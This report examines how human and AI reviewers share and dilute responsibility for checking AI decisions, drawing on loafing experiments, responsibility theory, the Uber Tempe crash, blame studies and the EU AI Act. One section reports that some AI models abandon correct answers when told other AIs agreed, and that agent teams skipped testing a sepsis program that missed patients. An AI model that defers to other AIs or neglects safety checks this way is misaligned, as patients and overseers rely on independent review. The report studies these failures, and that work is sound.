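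In the control room, both people checked at the same time. Reviewers in offices and hospitals more often work in sequence, and the second may or may not see the first one's conclusions. Experiments by Cymek and Manzey in 2022 suggest that seeing them makes a large difference. Participants checked the quality of chemicals alongside other tasks. Those who checked second and could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner did substantially less checking and missed more defects. When the ratings weren't passed on, neither partner reduced their effort. In both arrangements, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

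The only task in Cymek's 2024 experiments, modelled on breast-cancer screening, was to search 320 blurred images for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the 60-person experiment where partners could not see each other's marks, nobody's effort dropped measurably. A lone inspector found 40% of the targets, and a pair found 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, three per session compared with 1.6 for a lone inspector.

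In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The researcher had scripted these marks, which were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then omitted all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work. But second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone, and they found about as many of the nine unmarked targets as those people did. The pairs found 67% of these targets, again far more than one person did.

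These results favour double-checking much more than those from the control room do. One possible reason is that participants had no other task competing for their attention. Another is that a second reviewer helps most where one reviewer does badly, provided that a person can find the errors. If a lone reviewer catches only 40% of errors, two partners would each have to catch 44% fewer before together they did no better than one person. If the lone reviewer catches 80%, a 31% drop is enough, and at 95%, an 18% drop is enough.

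According to Cymek, some studies of real breast-cancer screening found that a second radiologist detects slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and in one the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. None of the studies measured how hard each radiologist looked, so they can't show whether loafing explains the disappointing results.

### A robot as the first checker

A person who reviews an AI system's output is already the second checker in a sequence. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. All of them uncovered each blurred image bit by bit with the mouse. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects. The robot's inspection was staged. Its marks were perfect until the last quarter of the session, when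 five defects were left unmarked.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time, and said that they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. A manager who timed the reviews, or logged which parts of each board students uncovered, would not have noticed the problem.

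The robot may still have helped. If the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last quarter, or 93%, whereas people working alone found about 80% of defects over the session. If the students had searched as well as the people working alone, they and the robot would have found 97%.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the students relaxed because they shared the task or because the robot had been right for so long, which would be ordinary automation bias. The difference matters to employers because individual feedback might reduce loafing without correcting misplaced trust.

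### When a larger crew does worse

Two slack reviewers may be only slightly better than one good one, and a third or fourth might make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted larger guard forces at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons. One cause can disable several guards at once, for example if one of them is working with the attackers. Guards may shirk because they rely on the others. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

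In Sagan's simple model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60% effective and together 84% effective. With five guards, each is 15% effective, and together they are less effective than a lone guard.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how one models guards' slackening as more are added. If each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, rather than by 15 percentage points, the force's effectiveness peaks above 90% and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, adding guards keeps helping until the force is large. The table shows the results of all three assumptions for forces of up to six guards.

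| Size of crew | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% | Each addition takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the percentage models more plausible, since experienced organisations employ large guard forces. A bigger force could also make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. But a rushed expansion can mean tired staff, weaker vetting and less training. The same would be true of a company that suddenly needed 19 more reviewers.

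Sagan's argument therefore shows that a larger crew can do worse, but not that real crews do. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it too assumed the strength of each effect. In the 2016 Berlin study, having a partner lowered individual checking by about 19 points, slightly more than Sagan assumed. But the study had no groups of three or more, where the table's columns differ most.

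Bunn proposed settling the matter with data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. An employer could run a similar test by planting known errors in files and comparing how many get past one, two and three reviewers.

### A theorem about shared decisions

Besides loafing, which concerns effort, there is the problem of whether anyone can later say whose decision it was. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that this problem is unavoidable in many procedures. It defines a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point during the procedure, they could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever everyone else did. Responsibility is diffuse if a procedure can end with two or more people responsible for the same outcome.

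Suppose that a bank clerk can refuse a loan or pass it to a manager, who then approves or refuses it.

| What happens | Could the clerk have guaranteed otherwise? | Could the manager have guaranteed otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Both let the loan through | Yes, by refusing it | Yes, by refusing it |
| The clerk passes it on and the manager refuses | No | Yes, by approving it |
| The clerk refuses | No, the manager might have refused anyway | No, the file never arrived |

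If the loan turns out to be bad, both are responsible and each can blame the other. The bank could avoid this by letting the manager decide every application and treating the clerk's opinion as advice. The manager would then be what Naumov and Tao call a dictator, someone who can secure any of the possible outcomes from the start. They prove that a decision involving two people can rule out diffusion only if one of them is a dictator.

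With three or more people, a procedure can avoid both diffusion of responsibility and a permanent dictator, but only by handing each case to one person who has full control of it. For instance, a clerk might send each application to one of two managers, who decides it alone. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship.

Giving one party the last word does not by itself remove diffusion of responsibility. Under the US Constitution, Congress has the last word on a bill because it can override the president's veto. If Congress fails to override a veto, the president still shares responsibility with Congress for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it.

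The theorem applies when people act in turn and know what the others have already done, so it does not cover a secret ballot in which everyone votes at once. A majority vote among three people avoids diffusion only because no single voter can guarantee the result, which means nobody is responsible for it under this definition.

The last row of the table shows that being responsible under this definition is very different from deserving blame, because the definition ignores what people knew and how hard they tried. A clerk who refuses a sound application out of laziness is not responsible for the refusal, because the manager might have refused it too. A clerk who passes on a skilful forgery is responsible for its approval, because the clerk could have refused it.

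The theorem also does not imply that one decision-maker is more accurate than two. Two people who can each stop a bad loan may well stop more bad loans than one could, though they will share responsibility for those they miss. A bank may reasonably accept this shared responsibility if it also records what each person checked.

### Three signatures on one file

Chains of sign-off combine several of these problems. Each person sees the earlier signatures and can assume that someone else checked the decision carefully. NaviHealth's case managers and physicians were in roughly this position.

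Suppose that an AI-drafted decision passes through an analyst, a manager and a compliance officer, each of whom would catch 80% of errors with a proper check. If all three checked every file independently, they would catch 99% of errors. If each instead properly checked a random half of the files and signed the rest on trust, they would catch 78%, slightly fewer than one person who properly checked every file.

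All three checkers would probably spend their time on files that look unusual, rather than a random selection, and approve the routine-looking ones without checking them. If they all check the same half and errors are equally common in both halves, together they catch just under 50% of the errors. Every file still carries three signatures, and the last person to sign had the most reason to think it safe because two others had already approved it.

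The Berlin results suggest that the compliance officer in such a chain would be more useful if they read the original documents before seeing the other two opinions. That takes more time, and it would not help with errors in documents that all three receive from the same AI summary.

### Evidence from working programmers

Most of the Berlin participants were students who worked for an hour or two on an unfamiliar task and had no career at stake. They also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more diligent than usual. Cymek and colleagues suspect that loafing is subtler in a laboratory than at work.

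Software companies offer some field evidence because they record who reviews each change to their code. At Meta, programmers sometimes asked a whole team for a review without naming anyone, and each member could assume that somebody else would respond. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment that Meta ran with 12,500 programmers in spring 2023. For half of them, software picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random whenever a request named only a team. Meta concluded that the bystander effect was real and that naming an individual had largely removed it. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer, although one developer had worried that the new assignments would take time from other reviews.

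*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), by contrast, analysed more than 66,000 code changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It found that review requests to a group were associated with higher review quality and no noticeable difference in speed. Developers also said they valued groups for spreading the work and helping people learn to review.

Meta's study is the stronger test of cause and effect because the company assigned the two conditions itself, whereas programmers at Mozilla may have sent different kinds of change to groups than to individuals. The studies also measured different things. Naming a person can get a review started without making it thorough, while a group request may let the person who knows the code best review it. Neither study tested whether two people reviewing the same change catch more errors than one.

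### AI systems as the extra checkers

Companies increasingly use AI for the second check too. Sumner, for example, had copies of Claude review one another's code for Bun. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it may not be independent.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models problems and told them that other AI systems had agreed on an answer. The other systems were fictitious, and the answer was always wrong. When told that two other systems agreed, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 43% accuracy on one set of tasks and from 98% to 9% on another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. In one condition, the written reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but only 23% of the final answers were correct.

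Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but they acknowledge that their test can't separate it from conformity. Either way, a model that sees an earlier verdict may repeat it, which is a problem for anyone adding AI checkers. The harm was greater when the supposed colleagues came from the model's own family than when they came from several companies.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents that worked together. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs low, but it was impossible to do both. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

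The teams' programs usually missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

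This was partly because each agent kept to its own piece. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap of the five models.

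These agents were following instructions to do a defined job, so their behaviour doesn't show that they felt less responsible, as people might. The result comes from one company's models, and another Claude model classified what the agents had done. But the pattern is quite similar to that of the three signatures, since nine agents worked on a program and often none of them tested whether it was safe. The teams did better when the manager made one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change any other agent's work. They came closest to the single agents when the manager also wrote down what a safe result required.

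A human reviewer who joins such a team at the end may feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI than with a colleague. In its first experiment, participants imagined assessing loans with either an AI or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome. But feeling responsible after a failure is different from checking well beforehand. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but missed more defects.

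## Who takes the blame when a reviewed AI decision goes wrong?

Suppose a newspaper finds out that the bank wrongly refused thousands of applicants, including the electrician. One prediction is that nobody will take the blame, because the loan officer, the bank and the vendor can each blame the others and nobody can punish software. The opposite prediction is that the loan officer will take all of it, because they clicked "agree" and signed the file.

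Both predictions could come true in the same case, because they partly concern different questions. Philosophers who expect that no one will be to blame are mostly asking who would deserve blame, while researchers who expect the nearest person to be blamed are asking who receives it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the first prediction its best-known form in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a crane drops its load, for example, the maker is responsible if a cable was faulty, and the operator is responsible if the crane was overloaded. But a machine that learns from experience acts on what it has learned rather than on instructions somebody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.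 It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

The bank's language model may not learn once it is in use, but much of the argument still applies because no engineer wrote a rule that a late invoice means lost income.

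One reply is that Matthias requires too much foresight before holding people responsible. Thompson's point about the manager's quota applies here too, since the bank knew that such systems make mistakes even if it could not have predicted this one. If people are responsible for the risks they choose to run, a responsibility gap remains only where everyone took reasonable care. Such harms happened long before AI, as when a patient died of a rare reaction to a drug that the doctor was right to prescribe.

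This reply seems largely correct, but it depends on knowing what reasonable care is. People may disagree about how much testing is enough for a new technology, and the vendor can then say it did what everyone else was doing.

Maximilian Kiener objects that AI produces too many responsible parties, not too few. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* describes this "responsibility abundance" as the difficulty of attributing responsibility clearly when several agents could bear it. It closely resembles the problem of many hands. Having too many responsible parties calls for a different remedy than having none. If there are several, an investigator has to work out what each one did, whereas if there are none, somebody would have to accept a duty to answer for harm that was not their fault.

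Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. We can also demand an explanation or insist that someone put things right, and neither requires finding a person who could have predicted the error.

Organisations often close the responsibility gap by appointing a reviewer. But a reviewer with two minutes per file cannot predict or control the system either, so if Matthias's rule excuses the vendor's engineers, it excuses the reviewer too.

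### Blaming the operators at Three Mile Island

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators end up filling gaps in responsibility. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

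One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the lost water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed.

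The operators also couldn't directly measure how much cooling water was left in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made a serious mistake. But managers had known for weeks about the blockages and chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, to save time and money. The plant's designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

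Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems at length but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Later experts put far more weight on the plant's design and management, yet popular accounts continued to blame the operators' mistakes.

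Elish chose well-known accidents to explain a pattern, so we can't tell from these cases how often it occurs. Three Mile Island is also a clear case because the operators were trying to do their job and had misleading information. It is harder to judge an operator who was not trying.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

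| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", without predicting a collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back hard braking for one second and gives no alert | About to look up |
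| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits watching a screen while driving. The driver told investigators that the distraction was the car's own tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that point.

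The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The driver in Tempe also had a clear view and a working brake, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were watching but had misleading instruments.

Uber's managers and engineers had also made the driver's attention almost the only protection against a software error. The system could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect this. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. If the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms.

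The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever the self-driving system was on. The companies said the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that a standard car would avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow sharply.

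About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car. That person had logged events on a laptop, and Uber decided that a new tablet made the task simple enough for the driver. The change let Uber run more cars. It also left the driver with little to do on a route that Uber's cars had covered about 50,000 times, and with nobody else in the car to notice phone use.

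Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018 and dismissed half of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. In late 2017, Uber had given the driver a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

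The NTSB investigated the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of safeguards against driver complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, so the order of these causes is not a ranking of guilt. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

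Prosecutors charged only the driver. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

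The driver was therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. Elish's term describes people with little control, and the driver had enough control to save Herzberg's life. The term would better fit a driver who had watched the road and relied on the alert, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. But prosecutors did not charge the people who had made a distracted driver so dangerous. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber's managers already knew from disciplinary records that some drivers used their phones.

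After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. These fixes show that the company had more ways to prevent such a crash than the driver did. Its earlier choices weren't necessarily all reckless, because some of the fixes took engineering work and their value is more obvious in hindsight.

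### Do people blame a human more when the partner is an AI?

We can't judge from one crash whether blame usually moves towards the human. The loan experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* test this more directly, in four scenario studies with 296 to 602 participants each. In the scenarios, an employee and their partner, either a colleague or an AI, had together made a mistake such as discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. Participants weren't told which of the two was at fault, and they rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

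| Whose responsibility participants rated | With a colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, for discrimination (first study) | 41 | 48 |
| Another person's, for a serious lending error | 51 | 66 |
| Another person's, for a filing error | 54 | 65 |
| Their own, for irresponsible lending | 48 | 59 |
| Their own, for discrimination (fourth study) | 45 | 56 |
| Another person's, for discrimination | 55 | 64 |

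The human received 7 to 14 more points whenever the partner was an AI, even when that human was the participant. The paper attributes this to people seeing an AI as acting within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have done otherwise. Its evidence did not support the alternative explanations that the AI threatened participants' self-worth or that participants thought it lacked a mind.

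People still judged themselves less harshly than they judged others. In the fourth study, participants working with an AI gave themselves 56 points, almost the same as they gave another person who worked with a colleague. So a reviewer may feel more responsible because of the AI and still be surprised by how harshly outsiders judge the same mistake.

The researchers had not preregistered the studies, meaning they had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings. Six differences in the same direction are unlikely to arise by chance alone. But the cases were imagined, with no real jobs or loans at stake, so the size of the effect in a real bank could be very different.

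The results also fall well short of the second prediction, that the human takes all the blame. In the experiments in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants gave AI assistants a share of the responsibility, even though most described the AI as a tool when asked afterwards.

Outsiders may misjudge how much a person contributed to a decision. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer tested this in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), an experiment in which one participant made decisions with an automated aid while another watched. When the observers judged the other person's responsibility, they did not take enough account of how capable the aid was. A manager who makes the same mistake could blame a reviewer for accepting a rare error from a system that was better at the task, even though following the system was the right policy.

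### More responsibility without more punishment

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people punish decision-makers at their own expense, rather than just say who was responsible. Each decision-maker read advice from a person, advice from GPT-4 or no advice, then chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Afterwards, 633 Americans learned what each decision-maker had read and chosen. They could give up some of their own points, which were worth real money, to take away three times as many from the decision-maker.

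| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 13 |
| No advice | 16 |
| Advice to be generous | 18 |

Evaluators showed no detectable difference in how much they paid to punish decision-makers advised by an AI and those advised by a person. But they assigned more responsibility, as in the loan studies, to decision-makers who followed selfish advice when it came from an AI.

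In this experiment, following bad advice reduced the decision-makers' punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it. If reviewers are treated the same way, they will be punished somewhat less for agreeing with a wrong recommendation and more for rejecting a right one. But the decision-makers were deliberately selfish, whereas a reviewer who misses an error usually means no harm. Studies of medical mistakes are closer to the reviewer's situation.

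### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits, including one about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They varied what the jurors heard about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the main results.

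| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's mistake was the same in every case, but it looked much worse to jurors when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. It looked slightly better when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong AI, and a good deal better if the jurors also knew that the AI makes such errors.

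A rough calculation shows how this could push a doctor to defer to the AI. Suppose a radiologist working without AI orders another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is at least 4%. Suppose also that only the fear of a verdict matters, that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and that the chance of losing equals the share of jurors who side with the patient. Sending home a patient with a 4% chance of a bleed then carries about a 2.2% risk of missing the bleed and losing in court (4% × 56%). If the AI has flagged the scan, the risk is about the same at a 3% chance of a bleed (3% × 75%).

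The radiologist would now order further scans for patients whose chance of a bleed is between 3% and 4%. This change reflects only the fear of blame, and is additional to any rise in the radiologist's estimate of that chance, which the AI's flag may rightly cause because it is also evidence. In the override model, the flag raises *R*, the loss from rejecting a recommendation that proves right.

Some of the extra scans will find bleeds, so this deference is not always bad for patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that others cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise costs for everyone. A patient who has an unnecessary scan is much less likely to sue than one whose doctor missed a bleed, so the doctor has little to lose by agreeing with the AI.

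The same calculation makes the radiologist less careful when the AI gives an all-clear. The threshold for ordering another scan rises from 4% to about 4.5%, and to nearly 7% if jurors would learn how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. Bernstein suggests that such error rates make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI. They could also protect a radiologist who agreed with the AI without looking properly.

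The same group later tested whether the radiologist's working routine matters. In a scenario given to 282 mock jurors, the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the patient was then given a drug that worsened the bleeding, and suffered irreversible harm. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

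The second reading did not help the patient in this story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Reading the scan twice may help in practice, because a doctor who looks first without the AI forms an independent opinion, but the study did not test that. A hospital could adopt the routine for legal protection and leave its radiologists too little time to do either reading well.

### Would doctors judge a colleague differently?

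In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate how reasonable a doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the case they read, a woman with ovarian cancer is harmed after her doctor either accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation about her chemotherapy dose. The study included both laypeople and physicians because jurors are laypeople, while judges in many countries rely on medical experts to say whether a doctor acted reasonably.

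The researchers mainly compare doctors who accept each recommendation with doctors who reject it. The treatment also differs between these doctors, because one who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives an unusual one. Grouping the researchers' averages by the dose the patient received separates the effect of accepting or rejecting the advice from the effect of the dose.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
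|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German adults | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| German physicians | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Americans' ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement mattered more when the dose was unusual. They rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one when the AI supported it, and clearly lower when it did not. The difference the AI's agreement made was too small to rule out chance in German physicians' ratings of the standard dose and in German laypeople's ratings of the unusual dose.

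Medical training, then, did not remove the advantage of agreeing with the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found a matching pattern among 2,000 adults several years earlier, so the pattern among Americans was not a passing reaction to a new technology.

The differences are modest, though. Every average is above the middle of the scale, so participants generally thought the doctor had acted reasonably, even when contradicting the AI. All participants judged a single written case, and the physicians came from university hospitals and may have had little experience as expert witnesses. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the threat of malpractice claims need not stop doctors from using AI, but the results are less reassuring for a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong.

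*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for brain bleeds. Twenty-one reported concern about their legal position when they override the tool. Only four said they tended to look less carefully after it had called a scan negative, but this figure is less reliable than the first because people are poor judges of their own vigilance.

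### Conscience, public blame and the courts

A reviewer's own sense of responsibility, the blame other people assign and the legal result can all differ. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper on creative work with AI, similarly distinguishes how answerable a person feels from that person's assigned duties and from the blame an audience assigns. It predicts that people will feel more answerable when they sense that they shaped the result. A reviewer who spends the day clicking "agree" may have little sense of shaping the result but still have the formal duty to catch every error.

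Legal outcomes depend on more than who seems to be at fault. The Tempe driver received a criminal conviction, while Uber settled privately and faced no charges. Most American malpractice claims also end in private settlements, so mock jurors' verdicts are better evidence of what lawyers might fear than of what doctors eventually pay.

Sometimes the person closest to the decision deserves the blame. Leib and colleagues mention American lawyers whom judges have fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. A lawyer who files false information without checking it usually had the time, training and authority to find the error. The bank's loan officer had only two minutes and a summary screen, so a judge who treated the officer like the lawyer would be punishing the officer for the bank's quota.

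Only the consequences a reviewer expects can affect the check. The Tempe driver had seen no reprimand in nine months of work, so a prosecution years later could not have made up for supervisors who never watched the recordings. The radiologists who worry about overriding AI may have the opposite problem. Even if their hospital's insurer would settle every claim at no cost to them, those who don't expect this may still order the extra scan.

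## How do laws and contracts divide responsibility among reviewers, employers and vendors?

Laws and contracts determine who pays for harm, though fear of blame can change a radiologist's decisions even if somebody else would pay. Some laws also set duties in advance, so that an organisation breaks the law by giving its reviewers no real chance to catch errors, even if nobody is harmed. The European Union has gone furthest in setting such duties. The United States relies more on lawsuits after the event, and one of them may decide whether a vendor is liable for rejections that its customers' recruiters approved.

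### What the AI Act requires of each party

The AI Act splits the duty to provide oversight between two companies. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, which is usually the vendor. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

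The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the provision is the first in EU law to name one. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Judging by the Berlin experiments, having reviewers check separately may matter as much as how many there are.

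The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to pose a risk. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A company that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

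The competence, training and authority required by Article 26 correspond fairly closely to the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Their fourth condition, fitting intentions, has no clear counterpart there. A NaviHealth case manager could be competent, trained and formally free to approve a longer stay, yet still have a target that each extra day makes harder to meet.

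A court could interpret the article more strictly. If managers discipline an employee for using a power, the employee arguably lacks the authority to use it, and "support" could include enough time to read the file. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time per case, so the bank's quota of 200 files a day is not clearly unlawful.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act gives the duty concerning automation bias to the vendor, when it should fall on the deployer instead, or at least as well. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and its causes include motivation and organisation as well as design. A vendor can put a warning on the screen but cannot lower the quota a customer sets for its reviewers. The duty is also difficult to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased requires some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would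 have decided, which is often unknown. They propose that the technical standards being written for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

A duty to raise awareness still has some value, since a warning made people check more in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. But the duty does little for a reviewer who already suspects an error and has good reason not to act on that suspicion.

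### Later dates and softer training duties

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

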